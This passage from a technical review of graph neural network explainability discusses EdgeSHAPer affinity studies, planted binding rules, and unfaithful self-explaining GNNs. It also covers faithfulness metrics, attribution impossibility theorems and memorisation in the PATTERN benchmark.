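Rewiring would also help interpret the gene groups each method favours. Among the 100 genes with the highest hub scores, integrated gradients favoured protein synthesis, saliency favoured receptors for a neurotransmitter, and GNNExplainer favoured smell receptors. The consensus favoured immune signalling and pathways around ERBB2, a gene with a known role in breast cancer. Higgins and colleagues consider the consensus result more coherent, which is a judgement of plausibility. If the same pathways appeared on rewired graphs, their appearance on the real graph would not show that the model had used the interactions within them.

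### Ligand memory or molecular interactions

A ligand is a small molecule that binds to a protein, and its affinity measures how strongly it binds. A graph of the protein–ligand complex has edges within the protein, within the ligand and between the two, the last of which are called interaction edges. A network that predicts affinity from how the molecules fit together should depend on the interaction edges, while one that recognises ligands from its training data could make its predictions without them.

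Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, investigated this with EdgeSHAPer, an explainer that estimates the Shapley value of each edge. The idea is to add the edges to the graph in a random order and record how much the prediction changes when edge $e$ arrives:

$$\phi_e = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(S_\pi \cup \{e\}) - f(S_\pi)\big]$$

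Here $\pi$ is a random order, $S_\pi$ is the set of edges that come before $e$, and $f$ is the network's prediction. Suppose a complex has one ligand edge and one interaction edge. The predicted affinity is 4 with neither, 6 with the ligand edge alone, 5 with the interaction edge alone and 7.5 with both. The ligand edge adds 2 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes second, so its value is their average, 2.25. The interaction edge gets 1.25, and the two values add up to the total change of 3.5. Real complexes have too many orders to try them all, so EdgeSHAPer samples them. Unlike GNNExplainer, it can give an edge a negative value. A drawback is that most of the partial graphs it feeds to the network look nothing like a real complex.

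Mastropietro and colleagues trained six architectures on the same data and counted how many of the 25 most important edges were of each type. The table gives percentages from EdgeSHAPer, with GNNExplainer's in brackets. GINE is a variant of GIN.

| Network | Ligand edges, average | Interaction edges, low affinity | Medium affinity | High affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70 (51) | 20 (25) | 27 (46) | 22 (53) |
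| GAT | 66 (64) | 17 (26) | 28 (29) | 24 (31) |
| GIN | 60 (69) | 17 (24) | 27 (25) | 30 (22) |
| GINE | 62 (71) | 28 (19) | 29 (27) | 27 (29) |
| GraphSAGE | 69 (62) | 20 (22) | 23 (33) | 20 (35) |
| GC-GNN | 45 (43) | 34 (41) | 45 (53) | 52 (58) |

Protein edges made up only 4 to 16 per cent on average. Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that the networks combine memorised ligands with learned interaction patterns, in a balance that depends on the model, and do not fully account for the interactions. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reported that two of the networks clearly learned more interactions as affinity rose. EdgeSHAPer shows the largest increases for GC-GNN and GIN, and almost none for GCN. GNNExplainer also shows an increase for GC-GNN, but none for GIN and a doubling for GCN.

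The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all edges belongs to each type. If two thirds of the edges in a typical graph belong to the ligand, choosing 25 at random would give percentages similar to those in most of the rows. Ligand size also limits the percentages. If each bond counts as one edge, a ligand with 15 bonds can fill at most 60 per cent of the 25 places, however much the network relies on it. Comparing the top 25 edges with random samples from the same graph would correct for both problems.

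The predictions were often poor. The typical error for high-affinity complexes was between 1.5 and 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 35 or more in binding strength. Errors were about as large for low affinities, but only 0.5 to 0.9 for medium ones. Always predicting something close to the average would also produce this pattern. GC-GNN gave the most weight to interactions but was no more accurate overall than the other models, so its explanations may describe a different way of computing a mediocre prediction.

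### What later affinity studies changed

An importance score can show that a network relies on the ligand, but not whether the network has memorised particular ligands or learned a general rule about, for instance, their size. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) tested how well affinity could be predicted from remembered ligands alone. For each of the 285 complexes in CASF2016, a standard benchmark, they found the five training complexes with the most similar ligands and averaged their affinities. Although this procedure uses no information about the protein, its predictions had a correlation of 0.707 with the measured values, competitive with some published deep-learning models.

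It worked so well partly because the test was too similar to the training data. Nearly half of the complexes in the CASF benchmarks closely resembled one in PDBbind, the database such models usually train on. Graber and colleagues removed these overlaps, along with some near-duplicates within the training data, and retrained two published models. The accuracy of Pafnucy, a convolutional network, fell almost to that of a simple search for similar complexes. GenScore, which uses graphs, lost much less. *HonestAffinity* (2026) cites drops in correlation of 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models on another split designed to prevent leakage.

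This supports the suspicion of ligand memory, though it implicates the training data as much as the architectures. It also doesn't rule out better networks. Graber and colleagues' own GNN, GEMS, remained accurate after training on the filtered data and failed when they left out the protein nodes. They take this failure as evidence of a genuine understanding of the interactions. However, leaving out the protein removes its identity as well as every interaction edge. A more specific test would be to keep both molecules, scramble only the edges between them and retrain. Filtering also didn't eliminate the information in the ligands, since averaging over the five most similar ones still gave a correlation of 0.625.

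*Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* (Teja Urrutia, Mastropietro and Bajorath, 2026) compared three GNNs that classify molecules without any protein data. The three had no significant differences in accuracy on 13 datasets, but their explanations differed. The explainers again disagreed with each other. For one misclassified molecule, GNNExplainer highlighted nearly the whole structure, including a long chain of carbon atoms that EdgeSHAPer left out.

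*Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* reports a more favourable result, that four attribution methods often selected overlapping sets of ligand atoms and that these atoms tended to touch the protein. Some agreement is expected because the methods all rely on gradients. Contact with the protein is better evidence because it comes from outside the model, but only if the selected atoms touch the protein more often than the ligand's other atoms do.

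### Planted binding rules

In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) avoided the uncertainty about the correct rule by defining 16 artificial binding rules, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine", where both terms name small groups of atoms. They labelled real molecules from the Zinc database by each rule and trained two kinds of GNN, a graph convolution model and a message-passing network. To reduce accidental correlations, they included equal numbers of molecules for every combination of present and absent groups.

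They then used integrated gradients to score the atoms and measured how well the scores matched the atoms in the rule. This "attribution AUC" is an early form of the plausibility measure that Fontanesi and colleagues later used. When a rule required a group to be absent, McCloskey and colleagues reversed the sign of the scores, and when several sets of atoms could justify a label, they kept the best match. An earlier version of the study, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), gives the results for each rule, and some of those for the graph convolution model are below.

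| Planted rule | AUROC of predictions | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No primary amine | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 |

A low value in the last column could mean that the explainer had failed or that the network had learned a different rule. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules near the atoms with unexpected scores. One molecule satisfied the rule of amine, ether and phenyl, and the network gave it a probability of 0.97. After they changed some atoms in its rings and inserted a carbon next to the amine, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such error for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

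McCloskey and colleagues also changed up to two atoms or bonds of each test molecule in nearly every chemically valid way, which made the test set about 5,000 times larger. Accuracy fell for almost all the rules, usually only slightly, so the networks' errors were rare, and the explanations helped to find them. However, McCloskey and colleagues chose the explanation-guided edits by hand and did not compare them with similar edits at low-scoring atoms. The errors prove that the networks did not follow the planted rules exactly, but they are weaker evidence that integrated gradients correctly located what the networks did use.

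The study's most practical idea is to take a hypothesis about what binds to a real protein, label molecules by it, and test whether a network learns the rule. For ADRB2, a receptor for adrenaline, one hypothesis requires a benzene ring, a chain of two carbons and a charged amine. McCloskey and colleagues relabelled an existing set of molecules by this rule, and a network trained on them classified held-out molecules perfectly. However, its attribution AUC was only 0.11, and only the charged amine consistently had high scores. The rule covers nine atoms, so the AUC would be 1/9, or 0.11, if the nitrogen ranked above every other atom in the molecule and the other eight ranked last. When they altered a molecule to break the rule, the network still gave it a probability of 0.995. Even if the hypothesis were correct, training on these molecules would not have taught the network the whole rule.

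### What an outside check could establish

A planted rule gives the right label for any molecule, including one that nobody has made. In the affinity studies, by contrast, an altered ligand's affinity is unknown until someone measures it, although crystal structures can show which atoms touch the protein. The TCGA study has the least ground truth. Nobody can say whether an altered pattern of gene activity would come from a tumour, and how well known the four cancer genes are is itself related to their degree.

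Higgins and colleagues tested their explainers on planted signals, but only in graphs of 8 to 12 nodes. In their hub test, they gave the neighbours a stronger signal than the centre (2.0 versus 0.8), so a faithful explainer would have produced the storm profile.

The ADRB2 procedure would work on the full gene network. One could keep the TCGA activity data and the STRING graph, and label a sample as positive if the average activity around a chosen gene is above the median. Choosing a hub in one experiment and a gene with few links in another would separate the effect of the planted signal from the effect of degree. If TP53 still ranked near the top when the label depended on a distant gene with few links, its high rank in the original study would be weak evidence about cancer.

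## Explanations unrelated to the computation, and what attribution cannot prove

A post-hoc explainer is separate from the network it describes, so its scores may be wrong about what the network computes. Self-explaining GNNs can have the same problem, even though they select a subgraph first and predict the label from it. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a network can label every graph correctly and still give an explanation unrelated to how it found the label.

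### How a subgraph can carry the label

Formally, a self-explaining GNN consists of a selector $e$, which picks a subgraph $R$ of the input graph $G$, and a classifier $g$, which sees only $R$:

$$f(G) = g(R), \qquad R = e(G) \subseteq G$$

The subgraph $R$ is the explanation. In practice the selector gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the highest scores determine the subgraph. Training adjusts both parts together, usually with a penalty that keeps the explanation small.

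In Azzolin and colleagues' example, the label is 1 if a graph has more blue nodes than red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, neither with any links. Since every graph has both, their presence gives no information about the label. The selector could nevertheless count the red and blue nodes, then pick the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if not. The classifier would then output 1 for violet and 0 for green. Given three red nodes and two blue ones, the selector would pick green and the classifier would correctly predict 0.

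A user would conclude that green nodes lead to label 0, but the network compared the numbers of red and blue nodes. The selector does the classifying, and the selected node only passes on the result. The choice of node is also arbitrary. Swapping the roles of green and violet in both parts would leave every prediction unchanged but reverse every explanation.

### The theorem and its conditions

Azzolin and colleagues call a set of nodes like the green and violet ones an anchor set. It has one node for each class, and every graph contains all of its nodes. They prove that whenever an anchor set exists, a selector and classifier of the kind above can reach the lowest possible expected loss. The proof covers five designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN). It also assumes that the graph fully determines its label, that the selector gives only its two extreme scores, and that the explanation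 contains at least one node.

In four of the five designs, the size penalty favours these explanations. SMGNN's loss, for example, includes the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V} p_u$$

where $p_u$ is the relevance score of node $u$, $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and 25 nodes, highlighting one node costs 0.04 and highlighting a five-node house costs 0.2. If both explanations lead to perfect predictions, the single node has the lower loss.

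A second theorem replaces the nodes with subgraphs, which need not appear in every graph. Each graph must contain at least one subgraph that stands for its label, and no subgraph may stand for two labels. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the correct explanation, selecting them incurs no greater penalty than selecting the correct explanation. BA2Motif appears to meet these conditions. All its graphs contain linked pairs of nodes and chains of three, so a selector could highlight a pair in cycle graphs and a chain in house graphs. This would incur a smaller penalty than highlighting the five-node motif, provided the selector could single out one pair or chain among many similar ones.

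The theorems show that such solutions exist and that the loss does not penalise them, but not that training will find them. The theorems also do not cover some designs, such as DIR, which always keeps a fixed proportion of the nodes.

### Sufficiency and necessity

In their 2025 paper on faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the network's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. An explanation with both properties is strictly faithful. Since nobody can try every change, the practical versions are averages:

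$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(G, G')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(G, G')\big]$$

Here $d(G, G')$ is the difference between the network's outputs for the original graph and an altered one. Altered graphs drawn from $p_R$ keep the explanation intact, while those drawn from $p_C$ keep everything else intact. The first value is low for a sufficient explanation and the second is high for a necessary one, although many published results rescale both so that higher is better.

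Existing metrics fit these formulas but alter the graph in different ways. Fidelity minus deletes everything outside the explanation, and its robust version deletes only a random subset of the edges there. Fidelity plus deletes the explanation itself.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that two such metrics can disagree as much as the scale of $d$ allows. In an experiment on graphs with planted motifs, they scored the sufficiency of three networks' explanations out of 100. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the alterations included swapping in the rest of another graph. When the alterations only deleted edges, GSAT came first with 84 to LECI's 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between seeds, so the change in ranking is weak evidence. The proof is more convincing, and it means that a faithfulness score has no clear meaning unless the reader knows which alterations produced it.

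Necessity metrics that delete each edge of an explanation with a fixed probability also fail to penalise irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge matters and the probability is 0.3. The metric will delete that edge in 30 per cent of its trials, whether the explanation has two edges or twenty. If the metric always deletes exactly one edge, the probability of deleting the important one falls from 1/2 in an explanation with two edges to 1/20 in one with twenty. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, the score from the fixed-probability kind of metric rose from 18 to 21. The score from their own version, which deletes a fixed number of edges, fell from 54 to 34.

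### Metrics that miss the failure

A useless explanation can pass most of these tests, as in the graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, where the green node is the explanation.

| Alteration | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything except the green node | 0, because zero red and zero blue nodes are a tie | Passes as sufficient |
| Delete edges outside the explanation | 0, because the counts do not change | Passes as sufficient |
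| Swap in the rest of another graph with label 0 | 0 | Passes as sufficient |
| Delete the green node | Undecided | Passes as necessary |
| Delete two red nodes | 1 | Fails |

Necessity tests are of no use here, since the classifier does depend on the green node.

Someone who controls the training can also plant such explanations. Azzolin and colleagues used planted explanations to test the metrics, since a good metric should reject them all. Besides the red and blue graphs, their datasets were handwritten digits as graphs of image patches, molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and tweets as graphs of words. They tested each explanation on up to 50 altered graphs and counted the explanation as rejected if any of those graphs gave the wrong result. The table shows the percentage of explanations rejected, with the range over three network designs.

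| Alteration | Red and blue | Digits | Molecules | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rest | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Delete random edges in the rest | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the rest | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The last row is the test that Azzolin and colleagues propose. It considers every graph $G'$ between the explanation and the full graph and takes the largest change in the output:

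$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

The test can delete any combination of nodes and edges, so it can find alterations that the narrower tests leave out. In practice it samples combinations at random, deleting each node outside the explanation with probability 1/2 and then doing the same with the remaining edges.

Sampling explains why the test rejects only about half of the planted explanations on the red and blue graphs. With 60 red nodes and 40 blue ones, a single trial has about a 1.8 per cent chance of leaving a blue majority, so 50 trials find one about 59 per cent of the time. With 70 red and 30 blue, 50 trials find one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Azzolin and colleagues found that with more trials the rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65 per cent, while the other metrics levelled off at about 17 per cent or did not improve.

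A metric that rejected every explanation would also do well in the table, so Azzolin and colleagues ran the metrics on explanations that contained all the relevant nodes, such as every red node in a graph with label 0. Their test rejected about 1 per cent of these on the red and blue graphs and between 1 and 7 per cent on the digits. The swapping test rejected 76 to 93 per cent on the red and blue graphs and 35 to 86 per cent on the digits, so its 99 per cent rejection rate on the planted digit explanations is weak evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones.

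They did not run this control on the molecules, where it would be hard to construct. A molecule with half its atoms missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may change its prediction for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept that their test will wrongly flag some faithful explanations in this way, because it also misses fewer unfaithful ones. The test also cannot detect irrelevant nodes in an explanation that is otherwise complete.

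An explanation can also look plausible when the network relies on something else. On CPatchMNIST, the digit dataset with coloured corner patches, two networks gave planted explanations that matched the digit almost perfectly. Giving the patches the colours of a different digit reduced accuracy from about 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent in one network and 3.4 per cent in the other.

### Explanations after ordinary training

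Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. Several of these networks produced misleading explanations too.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by the new test (%) | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue, SMGNN | 98.9 | 87 | Green and violet nodes |
| Red and blue, DIR | 98.0 | 70 | Green and violet nodes |
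| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2 | The digit |
| Molecules, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75 | Single atoms weakly related to the label |
| Molecules, GSAT | 80.6 | 65 | Single atoms weakly related to the label |
| Tweets, DIR | 82.5 | 50 | Punctuation and common words |
| Tweets, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4 | Emotional words |
| Tweets, GSAT | 84.0 | 0 | The whole graph |

SMGNN used background patches for digits and sensible words for tweets, so the design alone does not determine the outcome. GSAT's perfect result on tweets is trivial because its explanations cover the whole graph and leave nothing outside them.

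The settings made some of these failures unavoidable. Azzolin and colleagues limited DIR to 1 per cent of the nodes on the red and blue graphs, which is one or two nodes at most. In a graph with 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, an explanation needs 41 blue nodes to guarantee a blue majority whichever other nodes are removed. A rule that adds something up over the whole graph, such as one based on average degree, has no small sufficient explanation. Pressure towards small explanations would therefore hide the degree rule even in a network that used no other rule.

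### What applies to post-hoc explainers

The theorems about anchor sets do not apply to CAM, integrated gradients or GNNExplainer. These methods explain a network that already makes its predictions without them, so the network cannot use the explanation to pass on a label. Its training also did not favour one explanation over another.

A milder version of the problem applies to GNNExplainer, which searches for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. This is close to what fidelity minus measures. If a network predicts "cycle" whenever it detects no house, almost any single edge will preserve that prediction. An explanation consisting of one such edge would be small and sufficient by that measure, but uninformative.

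All the same disagreements between metrics arise here, because the definitions of sufficiency and necessity do not depend on where an explanation comes from. Azzolin and colleagues also prove that if a GNN without a selector is injective, meaning that it gives different outputs for different graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the entire graph. Deleting any edge would change the probabilities at least slightly. The result no longer holds if only changes in the predicted class are counted, so a useful faithfulness test has to tolerate small changes in the probabilities.

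The Extension Sufficiency Test could also help with the dispute over GIN on BA2grid, where CAM pointed to the grid and integrated gradients to degree. Isolating the grid does not distinguish the two rules, but a trial could keep the grid's nine nodes and twelve edges along with seven tree nodes and two other edges. The average degree would then be 28/16, or 1.75, which the degree rule puts in class 0 and the grid rule in class 1. The grid would therefore fail the test as an explanation if the network uses average degree and pass if it detects grids. A failure could also be due to the loose nodes, which never occur in training, so a pass would be more informative.

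### When a network does not use the planted motif

These tests compare an explanation with the network's behaviour. Many benchmarks instead compare it with a motif planted in the graph, but Faber and colleagues objected in 2021 that a network need not use that motif. The experimenter knows how the labels were generated, but training only requires the network to reproduce them.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* traces one of their cases to bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its outputs. Suppose the logit for "house" is 4 if the graph contains a house and 0 otherwise, while the logit for "cycle" is always 2. This network labels every graph in BA2Motif correctly. CAM divides up only the part of a logit that comes from the node vectors, and for "cycle" that part is zero. Every node therefore scores 0, and the AUROC against the cycle mask is 0.5, as for random scores. The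 explanation is still correct, because no node contributed to the "cycle" logit. Azzolin and colleagues removed the bias terms from their classifiers to discourage such default predictions.

Faber and colleagues add that a poorly trained network, or one whose architecture directs it to other parts of the graph, may not use the motif either. Even an accurate network may need only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle within a house led to the right prediction about as reliably as the whole house did. It proposes searching for the smallest motif that works for the particular network and treating that as the ground truth. That motif would be enough for the network to make its prediction, but the network may have used other evidence on a given graph.

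*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tries to solve the problem with a generator, ShapeGGen, whose graphs avoid the known pitfalls. A better dataset can make a network more likely to use the planted structure, but only a test of the trained network can confirm that it does. The paper also reports that leading explainers failed when the correct explanation was large, so they may struggle with rules that involve nodes all over the graph.

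### Identical scores for opposite behaviour

Even when an explainer computes its formula correctly, its scores may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied questions about how a small change in one feature affects a model's output, such as whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

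If a model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes that feature's score at $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. In the following models, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | Score | Output near the input |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Rises |
| $4x$ up to 0.5, then $3 - 2x$ | 1 | Falls |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | Constant |
| $1 - 2x$ up to 0.5, then $2x - 1$ | 0 | Rises |

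The first three have the same score but behave differently, and the last has a score of zero although its output is sensitive to the feature. The score depends on the whole path from the baseline, while the question is about the end of that path.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any score and any local behaviour, under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of models the user considers possible includes every model that has one of the behaviours in question near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

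The conclusion concerns any test that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour and its specificity the probability of correctly keeping to the first, each for the least favourable model. Under the assumptions,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and a coin toss achieves 1. The least favourable models might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered averages. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a normally distributed $a$, they chose an input of 1 and a range of baselines for which the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods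 sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

None of these experiments used graphs. The theorem applies to integrated gradients on continuous node features, and EdgeSHAPer's Shapley values are of the same type as SHAP's. It does not cover GNNExplainer, whose mask values need not sum to any particular value, or CAM, whose scores divide the logit among final node vectors rather than input features. These two methods may still have the limitation that the theorem proves for others.

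### Signals that nobody suspects

A user who already suspects a particular shortcut can check whether the explanation highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They added known artefacts to datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them, then assessed three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, methods based on human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples.

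None of the methods was effective when the user did not know about the artefact, especially if it was not visible, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also indicate that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. An explanation that highlights an artefact therefore does not prove that the model relies on it, and failing to find one is poor evidence that the model has no shortcut.

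Degree is similar to blur in this respect. It is a property of the whole graph, and someone looking for houses would not infer "average degree above a threshold" from a picture in which a few well-connected nodes stand out. Still, explanations helped Fontanesi and colleagues find the degree rule, which they had not suspected. They noticed a problem because GESN matched the motif mask poorly, and without a mask for comparison they might not have looked.

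*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Like the work of Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious signal with explanations of models that do not. This can show that an explainer responds to the signal, but a user with one trained network has no clean model to compare it with and would have to notice the signal in that network's explanations alone.

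### Choosing from a short list of rules

Defenders of attribution can argue that it can be used to choose between rules someone else has proposed, even if it cannot be used to discover rules unaided. For GESN, the question was whether its scores looked more like those of a network that adds up degrees or one that detects motifs. On BA2grid, GESN's CAM scores matched the two masks about as well as pure degree scores would, whereas scores that mark only the grid would have matched them differently.

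Under this reply, the second assumption of Bilodeau and colleagues no longer holds. Their proof constructs a model for each of two behaviours so that both models receive identical scores. If the user has good reason to consider only a few kinds of model, the constructed models are excluded and the proof does not apply. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that some restrictions on the models can make attribution work. If all the candidates are linear, for example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature the score $w_j x_j$, from which the user can calculate the weight $w_j$ exactly.

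The first assumption gives a weaker reason to exempt edges from the argument. An edge is either present or absent, so it cannot vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument only to discrete features with more than a few values. But integrated gradients gives edges fractional weights on the way from the baseline, and the network's behaviour at those weights still affects the scores.

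A short list of candidates is not enough if they produce the same scores, so the user has to choose graphs on which their scores differ. Suppose one network outputs 1 when a graph contains both a grid and a house, another outputs 1 when it contains either, and both output 0 otherwise. On a graph with both motifs, each motif has a Shapley value of 1/2 for both networks. Adding a motif raises the first network's output only if the other motif is already present, and the second's only if it is absent. On a graph with just a grid, the grid's value is 0 for the first network and 1 for the second.

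*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It contrasts this impossibility result with that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which needs fairly complex models, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. A motif is a natural group to score because its edges matter together.

The user also needs to know what scores the explainer gives for networks that follow each rule. This information was missing in the dispute over GIN on BA2grid, where integrated gradients might produce the degree pattern whichever rule the network follows. Suppose the pattern appeared in 90 per cent of networks that use degree and 80 per cent of networks that detect grids. Treating it as a sign of the degree rule would give a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity to grid detectors of 0.2. The total of 1.1 is barely better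 than the 1 expected from guessing. One-layer GINs could provide the reference scores for degree, since they cannot use anything else on these datasets. For the grid rule, one could train deeper GINs on graphs whose average degree is the same in both classes. Both kinds of network would need several training seeds, because explanations can change with the seed.

Even with good reference scores, the comparison only finds the best match among the listed rules. Some networks, perhaps including the two-layer GINs on BA2Motif, follow a rule that is not listed.

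## Checks that do not rely on importance scores

Errors in an explainer's importance scores carry over to the conclusions drawn from them. Researchers can also study a network without an explainer, by testing it on graphs where two rules predict different labels, changing or removing edges, or examining the numbers inside the network. These methods have different weaknesses from explainers, so their results can independently support or undermine an explanation.

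### New patterns in a familiar benchmark

PATTERN is a synthetic benchmark in which a small random graph, the pattern, is planted in a larger host graph, and a graph neural network has to label each node as pattern or host. The host nodes are divided into five blocks. Two host nodes share an edge with probability 0.5 if they are in the same block and 0.35 otherwise. A pattern node links to any other node, in the pattern or the host, with probability 0.5. Every node also has one of three feature values.

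Each graph in the PATTERN benchmark has a new host, but the patterns are reused. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) point out in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* that the generator draws 100 patterns once and plants each of them, with the same internal edges and features, in 100 training graphs, 20 validation graphs and 20 test graphs. A network can therefore do well either by detecting an unusually well-connected group of nodes or by remembering the patterns. An explainer might not distinguish the two, since it could highlight the pattern's nodes in either case.

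To test how well memorisation alone could perform, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi wrote a program with no trained parameters that copies the patterns from the training labels and searches each test graph for exact matches. The average of its accuracies on pattern nodes and host nodes was 96.6 per cent, higher than any published result. The lookup works because large patterns almost never arise by chance. A typical host contains about seven accidental copies of a given 10-node pattern but only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ of a 14-node one. On graphs with newly drawn patterns, the lookup's average accuracy was 50.6 per cent, about the same as labelling every node as host.

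A predictor given the generator's probabilities but not the patterns scored 86.8. Logistic regression on statistics of each node's neighbourhood within two links scored 86.6, and a node's degree and the size of its graph were enough for 85.2. With the generator's settings, a pattern node has about 58 links on average and a host node about 46, so degree is again an easy way to get a good score.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then trained five published architectures on the benchmark and tested them on two sets of new graphs, one with the training patterns and one with new patterns. The last column shows the drop in performance from the first set to the second, computed before rounding.

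| Method | Official test | New graphs, training patterns | New graphs, new patterns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 3.7 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 8.3 |
| PPGT | 90.7 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 8.2 |
| Predictor without the patterns | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 0.1 |
| Two-hop logistic regression | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
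| Lookup | 96.6 | 96.9 | 50.6 | 46.3 |

GRASS and PPGT, the two best networks on the official test, became the two worst on new patterns. Every network kept its score on new hosts with old patterns, so the new hosts did not cause the fall. Pattern size did not cause it either, since GRASS and PPGT still lost 8.1 points each when the new patterns were the same sizes as the old ones. Both also fell at least four points below the predictor that had no information about the patterns, so they had not simply added memory to ordinary detection. Their reliance on known patterns seems to have made them worse at detection.

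Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained CKGConv on altered data. When they left out 20 of the 100 patterns, its accuracy on the official test graphs containing those 20 was 3.3 to 5.1 points lower than after training on all 100. When every training and validation graph had a different pattern, CKGConv matched the predictor on new patterns and lost its advantage on the old ones. When they replaced the 100 patterns with 100 others, CKGConv had the advantage on the replacements instead. Reusing patterns is therefore enough to make CKGConv depend on them.

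The losses show what the networks' accuracy depends on, but not how the networks store or recognise a pattern. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi say they did not identify an internal mechanism. They also used only three or four training seeds per architecture. GatedGCN-PE, the benchmark's own message-passing model, showed no detectable dependence on the training patterns, so one can't assume that a GIN or GraphConv would memorise them.

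### Graphs that carry no information

Another way to find out whether a network uses the edges is to give it a task in which they are irrelevant. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues created such a task, called Sum, in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023). The label depends only on the sum of the node features. Each graph had 20 nodes with random features, and an edge joined each pair of nodes with probability 0.5. The network had separate weights for a node's own features and for its neighbours' features, so it could ignore the graph by setting the neighbour weights to zero.

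The network reached 94.5 per cent accuracy with the random edges and 97.5 per cent when trained on the same data without edges. Some real datasets showed a similar effect. On Enzymes, GraphConv scored 58.2 per cent with the original graphs, while a network without edges scored 64.2 per cent. On Proteins, the scores were 73.1 per cent with edges and 74.1 per cent without, a difference well within the variation between runs. On NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds, the edges helped, with scores of 76.5 per cent with them and 72.8 per cent without.

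Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then repeated the Sum task with several kinds of random graph. The network did best on regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree. One might expect it to have ignored the edges there, but its neighbour weights were larger than its own-feature weights. A linear network with one layer shows why this did no harm. With sum pooling, its output is

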